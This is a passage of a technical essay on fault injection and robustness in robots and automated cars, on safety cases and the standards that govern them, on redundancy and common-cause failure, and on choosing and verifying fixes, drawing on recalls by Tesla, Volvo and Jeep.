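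They tested the method in 480 episodes on real two-armed robots, with tasks such as lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts. With this method, adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robot's progress. A robot that paused for each plan got steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging the old and new plans was worse still, because the added delay made the arms shake so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

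These results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, but shirts and blankets stay still while the computer works. Wen and colleagues tested putting a bowl on a moving plate. With a 200-millisecond delay, the simpler methods they tried for keeping the arm moving did not consistently restore success, because smoother motion does not update the old image the arm is acting on.

Keeping the arm moving can worsen performance if the software ignores the delay. In *Homeward* (2026), unmodified policies that acted on images a quarter of a second old lost 15 to 48 percentage points because the arm repeated movements it had already made.

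### Weak motors and locked joints

In simulation, engineers can limit a motor's force to imitate wear, lock a joint at one angle, or let it swing freely. Most recent work of this kind is on four-legged robots and usually aims to train a policy that keeps the robot walking. Early studies covered only a few kinds of failure, according to *FT-WBC* (2026), and later ones varied which joint failed and how badly. If the robot also has an arm, a faulty leg joint can disrupt the arm's work, because the arm's reach depends on the body's posture.

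One way to train such a policy is to impair random joints throughout training, so that a single network learns to walk with many different faults. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses a separate network to identify failed motors from the robot's recent movements, then activates policies that specialise in that failure.

For cars, Jha and colleagues corrupted the commands sent to the actuators, which resembles a motor that fails to carry out its commands. In their random tests, full throttle for a single frame never caused a hazard, but full throttle for 20 or 30 frames in a row sometimes did. In one drive the car had too little time left to stop, while in another the software braked to make up for the extra speed. Apollo was more vulnerable to corrupted steering than to corrupted throttle. The car came closer to an obstacle or strayed further from the middle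 of its lane than in any normal drive in 46% of Apollo's simulations with corrupted steering, compared with 7% for the throttle. Ordinary control software can also make up for an actuator fault, as most of the controllers in *Beyond Planning* did with a steering bias.

### Whether compensation hides a fault

Policies can also learn to work around sensor faults. After Fei and colleagues retrained a model on more than 20,000 examples with varied conditions, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. *Cross-View Action Consistency* reports an increase from 16.8% to 87.2%, with no loss on the normal view. Simply mixing images from moved cameras into the training data also helped, but lowered success on the normal view from 91.1% to 78.7%.

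This kind of compensation hides a fault from anyone who judges a robot by whether it finishes the job. Suppose a four-legged robot learns to keep its weight off a weak leg. Each of the other three legs carries a third of the weight instead of a quarter, so its load rises by a third and its motors may wear out sooner. The robot still delivers its parcels, and nobody calls a technician until a second leg fails. A policy that tolerates a tilted camera could likewise keep working until the loose bracket holding the camera falls off.

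Compensation can also hide harm that is already happening. Suh and colleagues replaced the signal from a black scene camera with an average of normal training images, without retraining the model, π0.5. The model's success rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of episodes in which it disturbed other objects doubled from 6.7% to 13.3%. They also retrained versions of the model with one camera black in a fifth of the examples. In one version, the arm exceeded its joint speed limits less often when the wrist camera froze, but spent more time touching things it shouldn't.

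I still think a robot should compensate for a fault, since limping to a safe place is better than collapsing on somebody. But compensation should give people time to make the repair, and they need to know that one is due. A robot with a separate fault detector can send a technician its estimate of which motor has failed. A single network trained on random faults may not produce such an estimate.

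A fault might show up in how hard the system works to compensate for it. Jha and colleagues measured compensation by adding up how much more the car braked than in a normal run. An operator has no identical normal run to compare with, but could check whether a robot's left legs draw much more current than its right legs, or than the same legs on similar robots.

Some systems compensate for a fault by addressing its cause. In *Recovering the View* (2026), a real robot that could move its camera when something blocked the view succeeded in 73.3% of trials, compared with 43.3% for the best alternative. Moving the camera doesn't help if the lens is cracked.

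### From injected faults to real ones

Fault injection is very good at establishing cause. The researcher decides when the fault occurs and keeps everything else the same, so a consistent difference between runs with and without it must come from the fault. Fault injection can also confirm that a failure comes from an interaction, because engineers can test a slow chip and a flawed planner separately and then together.

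These experiments don't show how often a fault happens, which has to be measured on machines in use. A camera freeze that ruins every task but happens once in a million hours may matter less than a delay that ruins one task in ten every hot afternoon.

An injected fault may also differ from the real one. Xie and colleagues tested the networks with errors spread evenly over all bits, but their circuit analysis showed that low voltage mostly corrupts the high bits. Random flips would probably not reproduce the errors of Facebook's defective core, which failed only on particular calculations. A black image is a simplified version of a dirty lens, which may hide one corner of the picture and blur the rest. Results can also change between simulation and hardware. With its scene camera blacked out, π0.5 completed 28.9% of simulated tasks but nine out of ten on the real arm, although the robot and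 the task also differed.

Small samples make such differences hard to interpret. Nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. *vla.cpp* (2026), which tested added delay in sets of ten episodes, warns that samples of this size can barely detect changes near 100% success. Errors in the benchmark can distort even large simulated samples. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) examined every failure of two strong models on one robot benchmark and traced about two-thirds of them to the benchmark rather than the policy. Comparing runs with and without an injected fault removes some of this error, but only if the benchmark goes wrong equally often in both.

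Most experiments inject one fault at a time, but real faults can coincide. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a simulated vehicle went from safe to faulty behaviour when one sensor's signal arrived late and another's was stuck. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on one robot model, with 2,000 trials for each pair. If two changes act independently, and one leaves 80% of the normal success rate and the other 50%, for example, both together should leave 40%. The robot model consistently did worse with paired changes than this kind of calculation predicts, so tests of single faults can make a robot look more robust than it is.

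Testing every pair of faults would take too long. DriveFI's 41 types of fault make 820 pairs, and trying each pair in each of 2,400 frames, at nine minutes per simulation, would take almost 34 years for one scenario. Engineers have to choose pairs that could plausibly share a cause, such as delayed images and corrupted numbers, which a hot computer could produce together.

The results may not carry over to new weights either. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model that lost only 0.5 percentage points to sensor noise, compared with 14.8 for π0, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved, lower than π0's. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, keeping the arm moving during a delay raised π0.5's success rate by 33 percentage points but GR00T's by only 2. A model with a better average can also have a new weakness. *ΔWAM*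 (2026) reports that its model had the highest overall score of those compared on the LIBERO-Plus tests, 87.8%, but scored 14.9 points below the best competitor when the camera was moved. A developer who switched to it for the higher average could end up with robots that cope worse with a loose camera bracket.

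## How a safety case can cover model and hardware together

Fault injection can show that a car crashes when its camera freezes, but the developer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. The reasoning behind that decision belongs in a safety case. *Safety case* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines the term as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting.

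### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Suppose a developer claims that a car will stop for a van parked in its lane. The evidence is 1,000 test-track runs in which the car stopped every time. The argument has to include a reason why those runs are relevant to public roads, for example that the vans, speeds and lighting were similar.

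The weakest part of a safety case is often the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. If every test run used a clean camera lens, the evidence is accurate but hardly supports the claim that the car is safe with a dirty one.

A claim such as "the car is acceptably safe" is too broad to test directly, so engineers split it into smaller claims until they have evidence for each. AMLAS, a method described in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), provides reusable patterns for arguing that a learned component is safe within a larger system. The University of York's *SACE* covers whole autonomous systems. One step is to work out how the machine will keep risk low outside the conditions it was designed for. A car with a blinded camera is usually in this situation.

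### How the car standards divide the work

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by random or systematic faults in electrical and electronic systems. It does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a part works when it has no fault. The current edition dates from 2018. A 12-week ballot on a new draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management, began on 14 October 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026). The safety company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would appear in 2027.

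ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as a camera that can't see into low sun. The older standard covers departures from an intended function that is taken to be safe, while ISO 21448 covers whether that function is safe in the first place (ISO, 2022). ISO concedes that one could also call a functional insufficiency a systematic fault, but the measures against it are different. A second edition of ISO 21448 had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026.

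ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI elements, so it applies both to badly trained weights and to a flipped bit in the chip that uses them. In it, ISO says that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements, so the document concentrates on how to build an argument for each project. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full international standard, and ISO already plans to revise it.

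UL 4600 is an American standard for the whole autonomous product, built around the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition in March of that year. The standard covers maintenance and physical damage to sensors, which a developer might otherwise leave to repair shops. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a company could meet all of them and still have an inadequate safety case.

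*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 aren't enough for cars that drive without constant supervision, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a newer document on automated driving, to fill the gap. But UL 4600 applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, not to cars whose driver must watch the road. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance in those cars. In the version on EUR-Lex, the system may assist the driver but never replaces them, and the driver remains responsible. A safety case for such a car therefore needs evidence about drivers, such as how quickly they react to an alert after an hour of inactivity.

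### Robots and the UN rules

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots. A factory arm can become safe fairly simply by braking its joints and cutting the power, but a humanoid that does this falls over. In 2025 an ISO committee started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

A safety case for a humanoid is difficult because kneeling down safely requires working legs, sensors and a computer, and one of those may have just failed. Steer-by-wire cars, which have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, have a similar problem. iTeh Standards' *New Automotive Standards on Steer-by-Wire Safety and CAN High-Speed Networks* (2026) describes a standard for them that requires redundancy and defined stages of degradation, each with its own warnings. A humanoid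 could similarly walk more slowly after one fault and kneel before a second one occurs.

The UN adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. They rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Manufacturers must also fit a device that records safety-relevant data. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) quotes the definition of a driving system as "the collective hardware and software" that performs the whole driving task. A safety case that covered only the model would therefore omit part of the system.

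The two sets of rules have different legal effects. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that each country can choose to put into its own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that it doesn't change US law automatically. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it becomes law six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Officials and companies are still working out how to apply both sets of rules, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a first workshop on this in October.

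Neither set of rules contains a maximum crash rate. A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, argues that in the car industry this means only "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and compares it to choosing food because it isn't poisonous. This criticism seems a bit harsh on the UN rules, which also set the standard of a competent human driver, but two companies could read "unreasonable" very differently.

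### What can fall between the standards

The standards leave few gaps on paper, but each one depends on work done under another, and the people doing that work may be in different departments or companies.

In the earlier example, a hot chip runs slowly and the planner never checks an image's age. The hardware team working under ISO 26262 finds no malfunction. The team working under ISO 21448 tests the model on recorded images, which arrive on time because they come from a disk. The failure is within the scope of ISO 21448, since nobody specified how old an image may be and a missing specification counts as an insufficiency. However, the team will look for it only if someone considers that images might arrive late.

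Image-processing software and the model that uses its output can each pass their own assessment and still fail together. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) notes that a pre-processing component without AI falls under ISO 26262 even if it is part of an AI system, while the model after it falls under ISO/PAS 8800. Suppose a supplier updates the software that sharpens camera images. The new version meets its specification and people prefer its pictures, but the model learned from softer images and now misses some cyclists.

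ISO lists some causes of failure, such as weather and electromagnetic interference, under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A sensor's position also matters if vibration makes its output noisy, and the optical properties of a windscreen affect a camera behind it. An electronics team could easily overlook the sensor's bracket and the windscreen because they aren't electronic systems.

A safety case can also lack a risk target for the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level engineering. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper says this has not happened for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. A perception team may then show that its model detects 99.9% of pedestrians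 without anyone knowing whether the car needs 99% or 99.9999%.

### Assumptions and guarantees in a camera-based car

One way to close these gaps is to write a contract for each component, stating what it needs from the others in order to work (its assumptions) and what it then delivers (its guarantees). In *CUBICS* (2026), the guarantees of an upstream component, such as perception, serve as evidence for the assumptions of a downstream one. Each component has a separate contract for each kind of situation, so engineers don't need one fragile statistical model of the whole car.

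People often skip this step for sensors. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) catalogues the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. It finds that many analyses seem to rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate, even when they guarantee safety during sensor dropouts. Explicit assumptions about neural networks are rare.

Here is a fragment of a safety case for a car that relies on cameras. All the numbers are invented.

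| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Illustrative number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Usable images arrive on time | It detects obstacles early enough to stop | None in this fragment |
| Camera and computer | Power and temperature stay within limits | They deliver usable images on time | One impairment in 1,000 hours |
| Degradation detection | It can recognise an unusable or late image | The car slows down or warns the driver in time | Misses 10% of impairments |
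| Traffic | The road is usually clear during an impairment | A missed impairment rarely causes a crash | 1% of misses end in a crash |

"Usable" and "on time" need exact definitions. The model team might require an image less than 100 milliseconds old, counted from when light reached the sensor, while the hardware team counts from the timestamp, which leaves out part of the delay. Both teams could then meet their targets while the model gets images that are too old. The definition of "usable" should also rule out a frozen image with a fresh timestamp, since that image would count as on time.

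Multiplying the numbers gives the crash rate from impaired images:

1/1,000 × 10% × 1% = 1/1,000,000 per hour

In a million hours of driving, the cameras are impaired 1,000 times, the detector misses 100 of these, and one miss ends in a crash. A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have one such crash a day.

Now suppose an over-the-air update improves the car's ordinary driving but doubles the detector's miss rate to 20%:

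1/1,000 × 20% × 1% = 2/1,000,000 per hour

The fleet now has two of these crashes a day, though no camera has changed. The update might still make the cars safer overall. If it cuts other crashes from ten to eight per million hours, the total falls from 11 to 10. A manufacturer could reasonably release the update, but it would need a new safety case, because the old one claims one crash per million hours from impaired images, which is no longer true. The manufacturer should also check whether it could have made the improvement without making the detector worse.

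The update may change the other numbers too, because how often the images are "impaired" depends on what the model can handle. If the new model fails in light mist that the old one handled, the images may count as impaired once in 500 hours instead of once in 1,000. Together with the worse detector, this gives four crashes per million hours. The hardware team would have no reason to revise its figure, because the cameras work as they did before.

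The averages can also mislead. Suppose 90% of impairments are brief glare. The detector misses 5% of these, and none of the misses causes a crash. The other 10% are thick dust. The detector misses 55% of those, and each miss has a 10% chance of causing a crash. The average miss rate is still 10%, and with the detector switched off, 1% of all impairments would end in a crash, so multiplying the averages again gives one crash per million hours. But in a million hours there are 100 dust impairments, the detector misses 55, and the car crashes about 5.5 times. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because the detector misses more often in the conditions where a miss is more likely to cause a crash. Separate contracts for separate situations, as in *CUBICS*, would show this.

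The fragment also leaves out crashes that happen after the detector catches an impairment. The detector catches 900 in a million hours. If the car responds by stopping in its lane, and one stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, that adds 0.9 crashes and almost doubles the total.

Engineers can measure the miss rate much more easily than the crash rate, because they can inject 100 impairments in a week, whereas the cars would take about 100,000 hours to meet that many on the road. If the detector misses ten, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. The estimated crash rate could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 per million hours, even if the other numbers are right. *CUBICS* records how uncertain each guarantee is, so that ten misses in 100 trials carry less weight than 1,000 in 10,000.

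A reliable detector can make up for a model nobody fully understands. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents FAME, a monitor that checks an AI component while it runs and triggers a safe state when the component fails without any error signal. The argument under ISO 26262 is then mostly about the monitor, which is easier to verify than a neural network. This argument depends on the monitor catching the failures, which is in doubt for Tesla's degradation detection, the subject of NHTSA's investigation EA26002.

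### Redundancy and common-cause failure

The obvious way to reduce the number of impairments is to add a second sensor. Suppose each of two sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the car is in trouble only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

That is once in about 11,400 years of continuous driving. But suppose 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables the other one as well, such as a shared power supply. These shared failures alone give:

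5% × 1/10,000 = 5/1,000,000

Independent failures add less than one in 100 million to this, so they hardly matter. The chance of losing both sensors is now about 500 times the first estimate. A third sensor on the same power supply would barely help, because the shared cause would disable all three. Halving the shared causes would nearly halve the risk.

Two cameras behind one windscreen share the sun, dirt, glass and probably the image-processing software. A camera and a radar share less, but both may still depend on the same clock or computer. The contact switches that Amazon left off its MK30 drone might have been a useful check on the lidar, because raindrops don't press them. The two drone crashes in Oregon show that a software update can also be a common cause of failure, since sensors from different suppliers can all receive the same bad software at once.

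The driving model and its degradation detector can also fail together, since both use the same images. If both were trained on the same recordings, with little airborne dust in them, the model may miss a truck in the dust while the detector classifies the image as clear. The detector would be more independent if it also used other data, such as whether the camera and wheel sensors give matching estimates of how far the car has moved.

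The 5% is hard to establish. At that level, both sensors fail together about once in 200,000 hours, so a 20,000-hour test programme has roughly a 90% chance of recording no joint failure. Engineers might conclude that the sensors are independent when they have not tested for long enough. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 200,000 hours in 20 days, which is a good reason to record single and double sensor failures from the first day of sales.

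Redundancy also stops working if nobody notices the first failure. Suppose a dead sensor stays undetected until a service after 400 hours of driving. Each sensor then has about a 4% chance of failing before the service, and the chance that both do is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. That averages four in a million per hour, nearly as high as the rate from the shared cause. Each sensor therefore needs a regular test by itself, because the other sensor will otherwise hide its failure.

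A second sensor has a drawback even when it works. Two sensors are twice as likely as one to have a failure, so a robotaxi that has to pull over whenever either fails will pull over twice as often, sometimes in places where stopping is dangerous.

### When to reopen the case

A safety case describes a particular machine at a particular time. ISO/PAS 8800 covers periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument during operation, as well as retraining, revalidation and reapproval. The draft of ISO 26262 adapts the safety process to changes in existing systems. Neither approach requires a company to start again after every update, but the company does have to work out which claims the update could affect.

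| Change | Claims to check first | How they could become false |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The definition of a usable image, and the miss rate | The new model needs sharper images |
| New computer board | The age of images, and the arithmetic | The same weights run late on a hot day |
| Removed sensor | The independence of the remaining sensors | One cause can now blind all of them |
| Ageing parts | The rate of impairments | Scratches and loose brackets accumulate |
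| Field report | Whichever claim the event contradicts | The failure is more common than the tests suggested |

The company may not know that the hardware has changed. If a garage replaces a cracked windscreen with a cheaper one, the glass in front of the camera may bend light slightly differently. The weights, the camera and the software release are unchanged, so checking version numbers would not reveal the change. A supplier may also switch to another make of memory chip without changing the board's part number. Contracts help because they specify what has to stay true, such as the sharpness of the image, which the car can measure after a repair.

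Ageing is hard to cover because it happens gradually, not on a particular date. An EU rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to document that the system is free from unreasonable risk over its lifetime, which a test on new cars can't establish. If scratches double the rate of impairments by the time a car is eight years old, the crash rate in the example rises from one to two per million hours, even without an update. The manufacturer could set a limit in advance, such as one impairment in 700 hours, and reopen the safety case when cars of a given age exceed it.

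Waiting for crashes is a slow way to discover that a claim is false. Over 100,000 hours of driving, the expected result in the example is 100 impairments and ten misses, but only a 10% chance of at least one crash. A doubled miss rate would probably show up in the count of misses long before it affected the accident record. To count misses, the company needs another way to recognise impaired images that the detector passed, such as having people review a random sample of recordings. If the company counted only the detector's alerts, a worse detector would produce fewer of them, and the drop could be mistaken for better weather.

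### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that engineers should search for ways a system could cause harm, rather than try to show that it is safe, as a safety case requires. Someone who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't.

The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Several organisations had prepared a safety case for the aircraft over the preceding years. The Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, concluded that the safety case should have identified the danger but didn't. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years, so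 the work became a paperwork exercise. The danger also came partly from modifications made long after the original design, which is a good reason to take the table above seriously.

In the camera example, this could easily happen without any dishonesty. Suppose the company needs a result of one crash per million hours. Nobody knows precisely how often the images are impaired, how many impairments the detector misses or how many misses end in a crash, so engineers have to use judgement for each. If each value they choose is half the true one, each may look defensible, but the real crash rate will be eight times the one in the safety case.

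Defenders of safety cases reply that the alternatives have the same weakness. A company that has to pass a fixed test will build a car to pass that test, and nobody yet has a test for learned driving models that covers most of what matters. A safety case at least puts the reasoning in writing, so a critic can point to the step that fails. The Nimrod Review itself called for shorter safety cases, written and used by the people responsible for the aircraft, rather than for abolishing them.

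Some newer methods try to build the criticism into the safety case. Assurance 2.0, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies to self-driving cars, has engineers record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and then answer them or admit that they can't. In the camera example, one defeater would be that the detector was trained on the same recordings as the model. Leveson's own hazard analysis method, STPA, is also compatible with a safety case, and an annex to ISO/PAS 8800 gives a worked example of STPA.

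These replies are persuasive about what a good safety case could be, but less so about what a company in a hurry will write. Its engineers can record ten easy defeaters and leave out the difficult one. NCC Group's *Goal based regulation* warns that regulators can similarly reduce a broad goal such as "safe enough" to whatever is easiest to measure. An outside reviewer helps only if they can see the data and don't depend on the company for their next contract.

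Before the cars go on sale, the company could also publish the impairment and miss rates it expects and how it will measure them, and commit to the values at which it will restrict the system or withdraw an update. Its engineers might still be too optimistic, but after 100,000 hours of driving, outsiders would have some figures to compare with the forecast.

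## Choosing a fix and checking that it worked

When events on the road contradict a safety case, the company has to change the machine. It can often deal with a hardware fault by changing the software, which is usually the cheapest fix but not necessarily the best, because every fix leaves some risk.

### What each fix leaves behind

| Fix | When it suits | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Change the software so that it stops stressing the hardware | The part still works | Weakened parts may fail anyway, and a later release may bring the stress back |
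| Retrain the model to tolerate the fault | The inputs still contain what the model needs | The fault can get worse unnoticed, and the new weights may have new weaknesses |
| Replace the part | The part is broken or worn | Machines stay dangerous while they wait, and a new part of the same design may fail too |
| Add a sensor | The existing sensors can't pick up what matters | The new sensor can fail or disagree with the others |
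| Disable the function | The machine is safe without it | People lose any protection the function gave |
| Restrict where or when people use it | The danger arises only in known conditions | The machine or its user may not recognise those conditions |
| Withdraw the product | Nothing else is safe enough | Some owners keep using it |

Companies often combine fixes. In March 2026 Hyundai stopped selling some versions of its Palisade SUV because the power-folding seats might not detect a person in the way, a problem linked to a child's death in Ohio. According to The Washington Times (2026), it also began sending an interim over-the-air update. Families who already owned the car depended on the update, since the sales stop did not protect them.

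### Questions that narrow the choice

Four questions rule out most of the options.

1. Is the damage already done? If excess current has burned out a board, new software can protect only the boards that still work, and the rest need replacing.
2. Can telemetry, the data that machines send back to their maker, find the affected units? If it can, the company can replace the bad parts and leave the good ones alone. Otherwise it has to inspect every machine or treat them all as faulty.
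3. Can software restore the missing information? A model can learn to read a blurred image but not a blank one. If the information is gone, the machine needs another sensor or has to avoid the conditions that hide it.
4. How long will the interim risk last? A perfect part that arrives in a year may prevent fewer crashes than a mediocre update that arrives tonight.

An invented example shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a fault causes one crash every ten days across a fleet, or 36.5 a year. A software update that prevents 60% of the crashes is ready now and reaches practically every car. A new part would prevent all of them, but it won't be ready for six months. Owners then bring their cars in at a steady pace until 70% of the cars have the part at the end of the year, and the other 30% never get it.

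| Choice | Crashes in the first year | Crashes in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Update only | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Part only | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| Update, then part | 12.0 | 4.4 |

The update prevents more crashes in the first year, and the part prevents more after that, so the company should provide both. The company will be tempted to stop after the update, when complaints die down. Owners may also skip the workshop visit because their car seems fine, but the last row of the table assumes that they go.

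### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's open investigation EA26002 is a useful case for these questions because the failure could occur without a broken part. If the cameras work as designed, Tesla has no damaged units to find through telemetry or replace. It still needs to know which cars run the updated degradation detection and which could run it. NHTSA (2026) set out to establish both when it upgraded the investigation.

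Whether software can restore the missing information probably varies from crash to crash, and Tesla would have to replay its recordings to find out.

Almost two and a half years after Tesla began developing a better detector, the interim period continues, and cars that have the update may still carry much of the risk.

This is a good argument for restricting FSD in the meantime. Switching it off when the car detects poor visibility would rely on the detector that is in doubt, but the car can predict some of these conditions without its cameras. It can use the time, its position and its heading to calculate when it will be driving towards a low sun, and weather forecasts to predict fog, although not street by street.

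The car could then slow down in advance. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second hit a truck 120 metres ahead because the detector and the alert together took 1.5 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 60 metres during those delays and the driver's 1.5-second reaction, then another 29 metres under hard braking. It stops about 31 metres short of the truck, even though the detector is no faster.

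Tesla could start by lowering FSD's speed, or switching it off, when the car predicts glare or fog. It could then improve the detector, restore the warning chime, and decide about radar after replaying the crashes. Owners would find the restriction annoying, because their cars would slow down on many clear evenings when the cameras would have worked well enough. The restriction would also do little about a sudden cloud of dust. If most of the crashes involved dust that completely hid the vehicle ahead from the cameras, Tesla would need a new sensor or a much broader restriction.

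### How many machines get the fix

Many recalled cars are never repaired. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), the average completion rate was 73.4% for vehicle recalls filed in 2024 and 61.5% for those filed in 2021.

Over-the-air recalls can fix a much larger share of the affected cars. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in a recall of its Autopilot system, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Another Tesla recall, for software that might not detect an unlatched bonnet, had reached 99.3% of cars by July, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

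Wireless delivery may not explain the whole difference. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that completion rates also depend heavily on the age of the cars and the wait for a remedy. Recalls whose remedy was ready within 60 days typically reached about 80%, while those that took a year reached about 50%. When no car in the recall was more than three years old, the rate was 84%. Tesla's cars are fairly new on average, and its updates are often ready before the recall begins. But the Autopilot recall included cars from as far back as 2012, and 98.8% is still far above 84%, so avoiding the workshop visit probably helps a lot.

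Manufacturers report these rates, and NHTSA says it can't verify the number of repaired cars with the data it has. When it monitors completion, it classes as high risk all recalls with an over-the-air remedy, airbag recalls, and recalls of more than 150,000 light vehicles.

### Why an installed fix may not work

The Autopilot recall has one of the highest completion rates, but NHTSA still doubts that the remedy works. Before the recall, the agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and sent out an update.

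In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query, RQ24009, into whether Tesla's update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes that prompted concern after the update. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it, so a car could count as repaired with that part switched off. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall didn't include them.

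NHTSA also ran its own tests. With the camera covered, the agency couldn't identify a difference in when the updated and older software began warning the driver, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This was presumably the cabin camera, which watches the driver. The update might still help when that camera has a clear view, but a driver who covers it, or whose camera fails, seems to get the warnings no sooner than before.

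This test is better evidence than the 20 crashes. Two million cars would have some crashes even with an excellent remedy, and NHTSA's opening document contains no crash rates from before and after the update. Tesla could argue that the remedy prevented many other crashes, and nobody could disprove that from the count of 20. Nearly every car has the remedy, but nobody outside Tesla can say how much it helps. By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA had apparently not closed it.

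It usually takes a long time to tell from crash counts whether a fix worked. If a fault caused ten crashes a year and an update halved the rate, the company should expect about five crashes the following year. But there would be a 7% chance of five or fewer even if the update did nothing, and a smaller improvement would be even harder to tell from luck. An engineer can learn more in a week by covering the camera 100 times with each version of the software and timing the warnings. That test shows whether the warnings come earlier, but the company still needs road data to find out whether drivers respond to them.

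### When the fix breaks something else

In May 2025 Volvo recalled 413,151 cars because their rear-view cameras could fail, but the camera update created a more dangerous fault in some hybrids and electric cars. These cars could lose their brakes completely after coasting downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds in certain regenerative-braking modes, with no foot on a pedal. NHTSA reported one serious incident, captured on video. In June Volvo recalled 11,469 cars for a second update and advised owners not to drive them until they had installed it. By 15 July about 1,000 of the cars, or 9%, still hadn't downloaded it.

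The camera fix didn't last either. According to *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, a trade-site article from AutoSoftToday, Volvo had to replace it in December, and the completion rate went from 92.56% back to zero. NHTSA's total for Volvos in over-the-air recalls that year is 837,771, which is the sum of the three recalls, so it counts the same 413,151 cars twice. Repeat repairs to Volvos alone make up about a tenth of the 4.4 million cars in the agency's 2025 total for such recalls, so growth in that total is partly due to failed fixes.

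In October 2025 an update to Jeep Wrangler hybrids interrupted communication between the unit that handles the car's wireless connection and the processor that controls the hybrid system. The processor could then reset while the car was moving, which could cut power without warning. Jeep's maker, FCA, filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which covers 24,238 cars. FCA quickly stopped the power losses by changing a setting in its own computer systems, but the recall still had no final remedy in February 2026, according to NHTSA's annual report.

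Parts of a car share processors, power and communication links, so a change to one can disturb another that seems unrelated. A test of only the function that engineers meant to change would miss such a problem. For example, someone checking a rear-view camera would have no reason to test how the car coasts down a mountain.

### Tests and staged release

A company should test each release on every version of the hardware still in service, including old and hot units. The delayed rear image in Tesla's recall 26V283 affected only HW3 cars, so a test on Hardware 4 alone could have missed it. The tests should also include cold starts and waking from every sleep mode, the conditions in which the faults behind recalls 25V-002 and 21V-846 appeared. Each test should run long enough for a fault to develop. At 50 kilometres an hour, the Volvo fault took 1.4 kilometres of uninterrupted coasting to appear.

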